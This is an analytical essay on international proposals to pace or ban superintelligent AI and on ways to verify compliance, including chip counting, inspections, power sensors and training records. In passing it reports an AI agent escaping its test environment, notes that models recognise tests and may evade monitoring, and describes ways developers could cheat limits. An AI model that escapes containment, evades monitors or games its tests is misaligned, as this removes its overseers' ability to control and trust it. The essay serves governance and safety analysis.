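| Ban on superintelligence | Building AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly every field | Unclear, since nobody has built such a system | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public accepts it |
| Cap on training compute | Training a model with more than a set number of operations | Chips and how long they run | When the parties revise the number |
| Moving ceiling | Passing an agreed level of capability | A score that developers can compare | Each time developers show that their safeguards are good enough |

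### The case for a ban

Andrea Miotti leads ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for a worldwide ban. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), which TIME published during the UN General Assembly in September, he urged governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot".

Miotti's argument starts from a claim in *The AI Ban We Need* (2025) that nobody knows how to control AI vastly more competent than any human. If so, a state that won the race to build it could not control it and would lose along with everyone else. Miotti therefore argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) that no country has an interest in building superintelligence. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, applies the same reasoning to Britain, arguing that the country should ban superintelligence domestically and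 then gather a coalition of states for a global ban.

The argument persuades only governments that accept its first step. In the two-state game, a state that expects a terrible disaster holds back whatever its rival does. But a government that thinks its own companies could control superintelligence expects enormous gains from it, and Trump has called fears of extinction a conspiracy. So the shared interest Miotti describes exists only to the extent that governments believe the same evidence.

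Many supporters of a ban do not want it to last forever. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter from October 2025, called for a prohibition until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that development can be safe, as Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* reports. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, asked how anyone could prove superintelligence safe without first building it. Researchers could learn a good deal from weaker systems, but some doubt would remain, so the ban might last indefinitely if the letter's condition were read strictly.

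By September 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain had proposed bills to ban superintelligence (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to support the British bill, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI for what tomorrow's AI might do* (2026) objects that the American bill, from Senator Bernie Sanders, defines its target too broadly, because by the sponsors' own account AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban.

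Any ban that describes abilities in words is likely to be either too broad or too easy to dispute. A broad description covers products that millions of people use, while a narrow one lets a developer argue that its new system falls just outside it, and nobody can settle the argument until the system exists.

### A draft treaty with a cap on compute

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, tried to avoid this problem by limiting computing instead. Their draft agreement, published in November 2025, is for a coalition that the United States and China would lead.

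The draft would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations in total, or using more than 10^23 in the later stages of training, which teach a finished base model to reason and follow instructions. Developers could train models with between 10^22 and 10^24 operations only under monitoring. These limits would prevent companies from training the equivalent of GPT-4 again by the same method, though people could keep using existing models that the parties considered safe.

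The draft would require owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, to keep them in registered facilities that inspectors monitor. The H100 is an Nvidia chip from 2022 that can do roughly 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them, working at 40% of full speed, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations, so exempting smaller owners poses little danger. The draft also allows exemptions for uses such as self-driving cars, medical technology and safety tests.

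The parties would also have to stop research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This is the most intrusive part of the draft because it restricts what scientists may study and publish. Without it, though, a fixed cap on computing operations would not last, because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations as algorithms improve. Responses to a serious breach could escalate from sanctions to military force as a last resort.

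Scher and colleagues thought their terms would be enough to prevent superintelligence if states adopted them at once. They also warned that new methods could weaken the agreement and that the political will for it did not exist, and both warnings still hold a year later.

Other researchers have questioned whether training compute is a good thing to limit. Developers first train a model to predict huge amounts of text, a stage called pretraining, and then improve it with other methods. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* explains that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, so counting operations worked fairly well. Developers now gain a lot from the other methods, such as training on text that other models have written, and current rules often do not count this work. Caputo (2025) made a similar criticism in *Governing AI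 Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* and added that pretraining might be "hitting a wall". He was right about the other methods, but pretraining has since sped up.

Another kind of cap would limit the share of computing power that companies spend on making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose what they use their chips for and let an auditor check the figures. In their example, a company spends 64% of its computing power on making models more capable, 19% on serving customers and 4% on other research, including safety. Under a cap, it would move most of the 64% to the other uses. This would slow the discovery of new methods as well as the training of large models, and the company could earn money from the chips it moved to serving customers. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would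 delay runaway AI self-improvement by a year. They expect a year would probably be too short, and would use it to negotiate something more durable.

### A ceiling that rises with safeguards

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the heads of OpenAI, proposed an adjustable limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there is reason both to keep building AI and to limit it in this way. Under their two principles, as described by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Where the first limit is set should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

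One suggested yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Models read text in short pieces called tokens. If a model always gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss, and a lower loss means better predictions.

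OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had argued for the measure eight days earlier. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly a way of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of text. Better prediction should therefore improve abilities of every kind, including ones nobody has thought to test for, whether people or AI systems designed the model. Unlike a cap on compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms.

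Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of a model's perplexity on a sample of OpenAI's own code reaches about 0.68 to 0.7, though he did not know what they would be. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, this means a perplexity of about 2, equivalent to the uncertainty of a coin toss for each token. He proposed that developers promise not to cross a common limit until they reach a definite milestone in monitoring. His example was a replacement for the current method, reading a model's written reasoning, which he expects to become less reliable.

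Rapid recent progress makes it hard to choose a limit. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. If the first limit were set 0.05 below the latest model's loss, developers would have taken more than two years to reach it at the old rate. At the new rate they would take less than four months, leaving governments very little time to decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

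Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped from its test environment, and that the company says the pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The pause is some evidence that OpenAI is sincere, but it also shows why OpenAI would like its rivals to be under the same limit.

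### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but found three drawbacks in basing a limit on them.

One problem with limiting pretraining loss is that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's response to a proposed AI speed limit, reports two examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 against o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

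Kaplan also thinks companies could cheat with almost no downside, by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse while its useful abilities stay the same. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the example of a model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable. Inspectors would notice that trick, but they might miss subtler ones.

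His remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for reinforcement learning and has evidence that faulty tasks contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models.

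Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an idea of how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss. It compares 19 reasoning models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov does not assume, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The effect could be smaller, since companies would put more effort into everything the cap left out.

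Comparing companies is awkward too, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.2. The model that reads the word as one token has a loss of 1.2 per token, and the model that splits it in two has a loss of 0.6 per token. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...* (2026), the researcher David Manheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing loss per token would put Anthropic's models closer to any limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this was easy. They are probably right, since one can calculate the loss per letter instead.

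Pachocki had named several of these weaknesses and proposed using other measurements alongside perplexity. Kaplan would add a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they depend on tests, and newer models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. A combination seems better than any single measure, though negotiators would then have to agree on several. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, suggests first tracking how each company's models change over time, which avoids comparisons between companies.

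### What companies and governments said in September 2026

The idea of deliberately slowing AI development has spread from AI company employees to their bosses. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for "pacing" AI development.

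Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, joined the call on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks can keep up. He did not ask for a halt, and expected progress would "still seem fast". Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, reports that the leaders of other large AI companies joined in. Pachocki also said that AI companies could not deal with the risks alone, and called for common safety standards and more cooperation with governments (Outlook Business, *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns*).

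The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, summarised the following week's meeting of world leaders at the UN in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026). On 21 September the UN's scientific panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Finland and Norway led a group of 22 countries in declaring that people must keep control of AI. The next day Secretary-General Guterres called for the "responsible pacing" of AI. President Macron of France and President Stubb of Finland wanted stronger controls, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. On 23 September Altman and Amodei told the Security Council that countries should cooperate on common standards for testing models and on disclosing incidents.

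None of this set a limit on the most capable systems. A government can support human control or responsible pacing without accepting a numerical limit, a deadline or inspections. The country with the most advanced companies also opposed the whole idea. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so supporters and opponents argue about different things.

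Amodei became more specific on 30 November. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and will delay the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A waiting period is much easier to define than a level of intelligence, because a regulator needs only two dates. But it slows companies less than a ceiling on intelligence would, and each wait begins after the more capable model exists.

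### May competitors agree to slow down?

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They claimed that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

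American antitrust law forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, because the Supreme Court decided in 2007 that plaintiffs need facts suggesting that companies actually agreed, not just that they behaved similarly. A formal promise by several companies to stay below the same limit would be much easier to challenge in court, and good intentions might not make it legal. In 1978 the court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding protected public safety.

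Companies have safer ways to reach the same result. They may jointly lobby the government for a law that restricts them all, which the courts protect, and they may obey such a law once it exists. Each company can also adopt a limit by itself, which is how Kaplan describes Pachocki's plan. In November the US Chamber of Commerce found that most of the antitrust experts who answered its questions opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

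The lawsuit is therefore an obstacle mainly to private agreements, and it strengthens the case for governments to set the limit. If states put a treaty into national law, companies would not need to agree on a limit among themselves.

### Secret defection

If two states agreed to a limit, each might secretly break it while the other kept to it. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that an agreement can work without trust. She used to chair a group on risk at the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering.

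Wagman would have the two countries agree in advance on warning signs and on what each must do when one appears. She would not have them negotiate how fast AI may advance, since they will not agree on that. The warning signs could include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, and unusual increases in computing. If a dangerous ability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified kinds of work would have to slow or stop before any model had that ability. She accepts that perfect checking is impossible. It would be enough if cheating was likely enough to be discovered, and the consequences serious enough, that keeping the agreement was the better choice.

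Her plan is more practical than a permanent speed limit, because neither country has to give anything up until a warning sign appears. But somebody still has to decide what counts as a "rapid rise". Several of the signs are visible only inside a company, and the side that is ahead would probably see them first and lose most by reporting them. The plan therefore depends on methods of checking that the United States and China do not yet have.

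Manheim (2026), in *Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks*, proposes adding to any agreement a public commitment by states and companies that whoever breaks the rules should lose more than they gained. The penalty has to be larger than the gain because violators may escape punishment. If a secret project is worth 100 points to its builders and they see a 50% chance of being punished, a 100-point penalty still leaves them an expected gain of 50. The penalty would have to exceed 200 points to make the project a bad bet.

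Unusually, in Manheim's proposal the punishment might come from the superintelligence itself. If the secret project succeeded in building one, human governments might be too weak to act. But the system would know about the agreement, because so many people had written about it, and if it shared ordinary human values, it might refuse to reward its makers for cheating. Anyone planning to cheat would have to consider this. Manheim argues that building a system that did not share those values would be even more foolish.

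A third possibility is that the system simply obeys its makers. Manheim thinks such a system would be untrustworthy and disastrous for its makers too, but a government that disagreed would not be deterred, and governments confident of their control are the most likely to start a secret project. Such governments could also remove discussions of the agreement from the training data, or persuade themselves that the other side cheated first. Manheim accepts that his proposal cannot ensure safety, but he expects it to shift incentives at least marginally away from the most dangerous outcomes. Because it costs almost nothing, even a small effect may justify it.

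### Chips and know-how that pile up

A country that leaves a nuclear treaty still needs time to build a bomb. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and first tested a weapon in October 2006. A country that left an AI agreement could act much faster if it already had the chips. A data centre with 100,000 H100s, running at the same 40% of full speed, would pass MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about seven hours. A training run a thousand times larger would take nine or ten months on those chips, or about a month on a million.

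Monitoring data centres would show that something was wrong but might leave states little time to respond. States could gain more time by limiting how many chips anyone may own or gather in one place, but these limits would also restrict useful work.

Know-how is harder to limit than chips. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post about OpenAI's proposal, objects that researchers would keep improving their methods while a ceiling stopped them from training larger models. Progress could then jump when the ceiling rose or a rival stole the methods. Like Larsen and Dean, he prefers caps on the computing that companies use for research. MIRI's draft restricts the research itself for the same reason.

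The possibility of theft is also an argument for limits. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies learn from American models and might steal American methods, so a slowdown in the United States would slow China too. How much depends on how heavily Chinese developers rely on American work, which outsiders can only guess.

### The cost of waiting

Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, people would die because of a delay. About 60 million people die each year, so if superintelligence would prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean six million deaths that it could have prevented. Counting only people alive today, a one-year delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about 0.07 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower it by about 0.7 points.

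People who think the danger is serious will find these requirements easy to meet. But a delay lowers the danger only if people use it well. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later in a worse position, for instance after less careful developers have caught up. On this view, the open-ended ban has the largest downside and the moving ceiling the smallest, because developers can end each wait by improving their safeguards. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a middle course, proposed by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Thomas Larsen, that would spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

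Some of the benefits don't depend on superintelligence. Hospitals could keep using existing models under MIRI's draft, and its exemption for medical technology could allow new specialised ones. Nobody knows how many of the hoped-for medical advances would need a general system above the limit.

### Power for the enforcers

Somebody would have to decide when a ban ends. Ball expects that governments would therefore set up one approved institution to build superintelligence and show that it is safe. A group of governments, which already have armies and police, would then control the most powerful technology in the world, which he called "the worst possible way to build superintelligence". His objection does not apply to a ban without such an institution, but supporters of that kind of ban still have to explain how anyone could gather the evidence to lift it.

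If companies enforced a ceiling themselves, a few of them would hold the power. They would choose the measure and judge one another's safeguards, and they could set conditions that a new competitor could not afford to meet. Regulators or independent auditors could make those decisions instead, but OpenAI's proposal does not name any.

Enforcement would also be uneven. The parties to MIRI's agreement might be able to make a believable threat of force against a small country that built a secret data centre, but hardly against the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons. To hold each other to the agreement, those two would have to rely on measures such as cutting off trade or resuming their own development.

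## How could compliance be checked?

States are unlikely to accept limits on their own AI companies unless they can check whether other states are keeping to the same limits. Most proposals for doing this borrow from nuclear safeguards, the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear material.

### How nuclear inspectors work

According to the IAEA's *Safeguards explained*, a state first declares its nuclear material and facilities. Each year the agency compares the declaration with everything else it knows about the country, plans and carries out checks, and draws a conclusion about that state.

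The IAEA's basic method is accounting, which it likens to the audit of a bank. Inspectors compare a plant's books with what the state reported, then count, weigh and measure the nuclear material to confirm that it is there. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved it. Inspectors also collect environmental samples, because traces of material can reveal undeclared work.

Nuclear safeguards are meant to detect missing material soon enough for other states to react. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium as roughly enough for one bomb, and an IAEA (2025) report on Iran gives one month as the target for detecting that this much is missing. At large plants, small measurement errors can hide a lot of material. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and inspectors can measure it only to within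 1%, they could miss 80 kilograms, ten times the agency's figure for a plutonium bomb.

Accounting also cannot find material that a state never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly checked its declared material. The inspectors discovered the size of the programme only after the Gulf War of 1991. States then wrote the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors more information and access to more places. The EU told the agency's board in June 2026 that the protocol was indispensable for credible assurance about undeclared material.

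Inspectors can also lose access altogether. Military attacks damaged several Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later, the IAEA (2026) reported that it had not returned to any of them and had lost "continuity of knowledge" of the material there, meaning it could no longer connect its old records with what exists now. A joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), blamed Iran for keeping inspectors out. Inspectors checking an AI agreement would depend on access in the same way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that an agreement could at least define a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself.

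### Counting chips

Inspectors can track chips much as they track uranium, because training an advanced model takes a great many chips, few firms make them, and they can be counted.

An H100 chip running at 40% of its full speed of 10^15 operations a second does about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days. A company with 30,000 chips would finish in 96 days, while somebody with 300 hidden chips would need 26 years.

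On these figures, inspectors could look only for large collections of chips. But developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an earlier Epoch AI estimate that the computing needed halves about every eight months. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* now gives a best guess of a tenfold fall each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The table shows how many chips would be needed in future to do in 96 days what 30,000 chips can do in that time today.

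| Yearly fall in the computing needed | Chips after one year | Chips after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end) | 15,000 | 7,500 |
| 2.8 times (halving every eight months) | 10,600 | 3,750 |
| 10 times (best guess) | 3,000 | 300 |
| 50 times (high end) | 600 | 12 |

By the best estimate, the job that would take the 300 hidden chips 26 years today could take them 96 days two years from now.

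The range is wide partly because companies often don't publish how much computing power they use, and the Epoch AI post calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 times a year by one method and 60 by another. A small hidden group might gain less than the average, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the gains it estimates, on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help large training runs more than small ones.

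The hidden chips would also produce models no better than today's best. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continues, developers working openly will use 25 times as much in two years, and will have better methods too. A cheat would then be less likely to overtake everyone else, but a hidden model as good as today's best might already be able to help somebody do serious harm.

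Large sites raise a different problem because they can finish a training run quickly. The largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If all of it were used for one training run at the same 40%, the run would pass 10^26 operations in about two days. An inspector who came once a month could miss the whole run, so the biggest sites need continuous monitoring by people or equipment.

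### What each method can find

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 hardware methods by how close they are to use, from ready now to speculative. The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along than they have revealed. The readiness column below mostly follows Ansari's ratings, and the entries on people and intelligence draw on work by Baker's group.

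| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | Secrets it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Chips missing from their declared owner or site | Chips sold before it began, unless owners declare them; what any chip does | How much computing each company or army has | Near-term |
| Data-centre inspection | Undeclared chips, missing chips, broken seals | Events between visits; which programs ran | The layout and equipment of the site | Ready now |
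| Satellite and power data | Large sites that nobody declared | Small sites; the difference between AI and other heavy computing | How busy a site is, if inspectors read its meters | Ready for rough detection |
| Power sensors on chips | Work that differs from what the owner declared | Chips without sensors; whether a model is dangerous | The pattern of a company's work | Tested on one chip |
| Training records | False claims about a declared run | Runs that nobody recorded | The model, its data and its code, unless a protected computer does the checking | Needs research |
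| On-chip metering | More computing than the owner declared | Chips without meters; the purpose of the computing | The use of every chip | Needs research |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Any breach that staff know about | Breaches known only to a small, loyal group | Whatever the staff know | Ready, with uncertain results |
| Intelligence | Potentially any breach | Whatever a state hides well | The spying state's sources, if it shares its evidence | In use now |

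### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that registries of chips and of data centres would each take less than a year to set up. Fewer than two dozen plants made advanced chips in 2023, so officials could record each chip as it left the factory and update the entry whenever it changed hands. Belfield proposes adding random audits. If 1% of the chips on a register had gone missing, inspectors who asked to see 300 at random would have a 95% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

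Chips could also help confirm their own location. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so an answer within 10 milliseconds proves the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

American politicians are already arguing about this idea. The Chip Security Act, a bill against smuggling to China, would require checks on the location of advanced chips through inspections, company statements or signals from the chips. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could track the chips, according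 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is one of three chip bills that senators may add to the annual defence bill. On 3 December the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed adding a group of chip measures to the defence bill, as Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports.

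The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that a built-in location check could make the systems that rely on the chip easier to hack. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* replies that the bill does not require a kill switch or a feature that disables chips outside a permitted area. This reply addresses concerns about remote control better than concerns about software flaws, which any new feature can introduce.

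Even a perfect location check would not show who is using a chip or for what purpose. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), by the AI policy think tank IAPS, treats these as separate tasks.

Satellites and electricity data can help find undeclared chips. A thousand H100s need about one megawatt. A site with 30,000 uses about as much electricity as 30,000 American homes and gives off heat that infrared cameras can detect. But 300 chips use only about as much as a large supermarket. Electricity use also looks much the same whether a computer is training an AI model or simulating the climate. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would raise a false alarm.

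Inspectors can settle many doubts about compliance by visiting data centres. This requires no new technology, but it takes a lot of people. In 2024 the IAEA made more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear sites. Tens of thousands of data centres may use more than a megawatt, so inspectors would have to concentrate on the largest and sample the rest. Uppsala University (2026) compared past treaties and found that states most often inspect each other directly, without a separate organisation.

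### Finding out what the chips did

Suppose Norvia, the imaginary state that failed its audit, has registered all 30,000 chips in one of its data centres. Over 96 days, the chips could do about 10^26 operations. The owner recorded using 5 × 10^25 to serve customers and 2 × 10^25 for research, which leaves 3 × 10^25 unexplained. The chips may have been idle, or they may have trained a model that nobody declared. Power readings would show which chips had been busy.

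This is the AI version of nuclear accounting, and it has the same weakness. The 40% figure is an estimate. If the chips could have run at anywhere from 35% to 45% of full speed, the total could be off by an eighth in either direction, which is the work of 3,750 chips. A small discrepancy would prove nothing, so inspectors need better evidence about what each chip was doing.

Sensors may provide some evidence of compliance. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia chip and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work. A program learned the current's normal pattern and raised an alarm when the current deviated from it. The program caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training in the test, typically within three seconds. It required no access to the model or its data, and no examples of forbidden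 work.

The program also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 30,000 chips would produce about 3,400 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together, as should happen in a large training run, but nobody has shown how well this works. The method also depends on honest and complete recordings of permitted work, so inspectors would have to supervise the recording. Kimpson also used a model thousands of times smaller than the leading models.

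Training records could give inspectors a fuller account. While a model trains, the developer regularly saves copies of it and calculates a hash of each, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The developer gives inspectors the hashes at once but keeps the files. Later the inspectors choose a few stretches of the training, and a protected computer repeats them and compares the results with the saved copies. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system of this kind for fine-tuning, the adjustment of an existing model. The system first matches hashes to show that the records are unchanged, then recalculates small blocks of the work to show that it was genuine.

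If 1% of the stretches were false, checking 300 at random would again give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But inspectors cannot use the records of one run to detect another that the developer never mentioned, so they would still have to account for the rest of the chips' time. Ansari says the method needs research because existing versions are not provably secure and none works at the scale of frontier training.

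Both sides would also have to trust whoever supplies the protected computer. An American company would not put its model on a Chinese-built machine, and a Chinese inspector would not trust results from an American-built one. According to the forum post *If you can't trust, then verify*, the United States and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust, despite decades of arms-control talks.

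Engineers are looking for ways around this. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a recording device that would copy the light signal in every cable entering or leaving a data centre and store hashes of all the data. An auditor could later demand the data behind any hash and have it checked in a facility that protects secrets. The device would not need any processor that both sides trust. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration model in a few months, but nobody had done so when they published the design in June.

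A meter inside the chip would be the most direct way to check compliance. The H100 chip already has counters for its operations, but its designers meant them for finding faults, and an owner could tamper with them to mislead inspectors. A secure meter would need new circuits, which in one design would take up less than 1% of the chip. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

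Growth in chip sales could shorten the second wait. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter multiplies by about 2.5 each year, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, then two years after all new chips began to include meters, older chips would make up only about 16% of all the computing power ever sold. Inspectors would still have to keep track of those older chips, because they would include every chip that trained the models of 2026.

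Some designs go further and make a chip stop working unless an authority keeps renewing its licence. The authority could then control chips as well as check compliance, and most countries would fear that the United States held that power. One proposed remedy is to require approval from several governments before anyone can disable a chip.

### People who know

Baker and colleagues, mainly from the research organisation RAND, describe six layers of checking. Three rely on hardware, namely features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could produce evidence even if the others failed.

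A large secret project needs many people, and any of them may talk. If each person independently had a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, a project with 50 staff would face a 64% chance of exposure that year. With 10 staff, the chance would be 18%. Assuming independence overstates the chance of exposure, since colleagues who believe in a project, or fear the same police, tend to stay silent together.

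The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that insiders can be valuable sources but may take years to come forward. Western governments learned much about its size from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected in 1989, more than a decade after the treaty banning such weapons came into force.

Governments can set up whistleblower programmes without waiting for new technology. On 20 May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill to create one for chip smuggling, with no senator objecting (Fang, 2026, *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*). An international agreement would need to give staff a safe way to contact inspectors, and states would have to promise not to punish staff who did so. Such a promise is hard to enforce when the government itself is running a secret project.

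Intelligence agencies can look for violations without permission, and the United States and China already watch each other closely. But a government that accuses a rival on the basis of secret evidence may be unable to show that evidence to other states, which would then have to take its word.

Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three methods each had a 50% chance of catching a breach and failed for unrelated reasons, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time. But methods that require entry to a site all fail when a state refuses access, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's did in Iran. Satellites, informants and spies would still work, which is a good reason not to rely on hardware alone.

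### How much of this is ready?

Ansari concludes that the methods a treaty most needs are also the least mature. This is true of methods for finding out what chips were used for, but less true of methods for finding the chips. Physical inspection and power monitoring are rated as strong tools for a treaty in the same ratings, and both are available now. An agreement to declare large data centres and let inspectors count the chips would not require new technology.

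Estimates of how long the rest will take vary. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford study, proposes special-purpose monitoring devices in data centres and a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that would analyse the results without revealing secrets. It estimates that this could work within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Ansari expects the hardest methods to take six to eight years or more. One reason for the difference is that engineers can attach outside devices to existing chips but can build internal features only into new chips.

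The delay matters because governments can demand new features in chips only while a few friendly countries make nearly all the best ones. Ansari estimates that this advantage might fade between about 2032 and 2036. Work on secure meters that began in 2026 could finish barely in time.

States could manage without the missing technology by accepting a blunter rule. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would require owners to switch off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify. Inspectors can easily confirm that a chip has no power. But companies that have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips would fight the rule, and hospitals and banks that depend on the data centres housing those chips would suffer.

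### What a count of chips cannot show

Even if all of this worked and inspectors knew exactly how much computing every developer used for training, they would still know little about several sources of danger.

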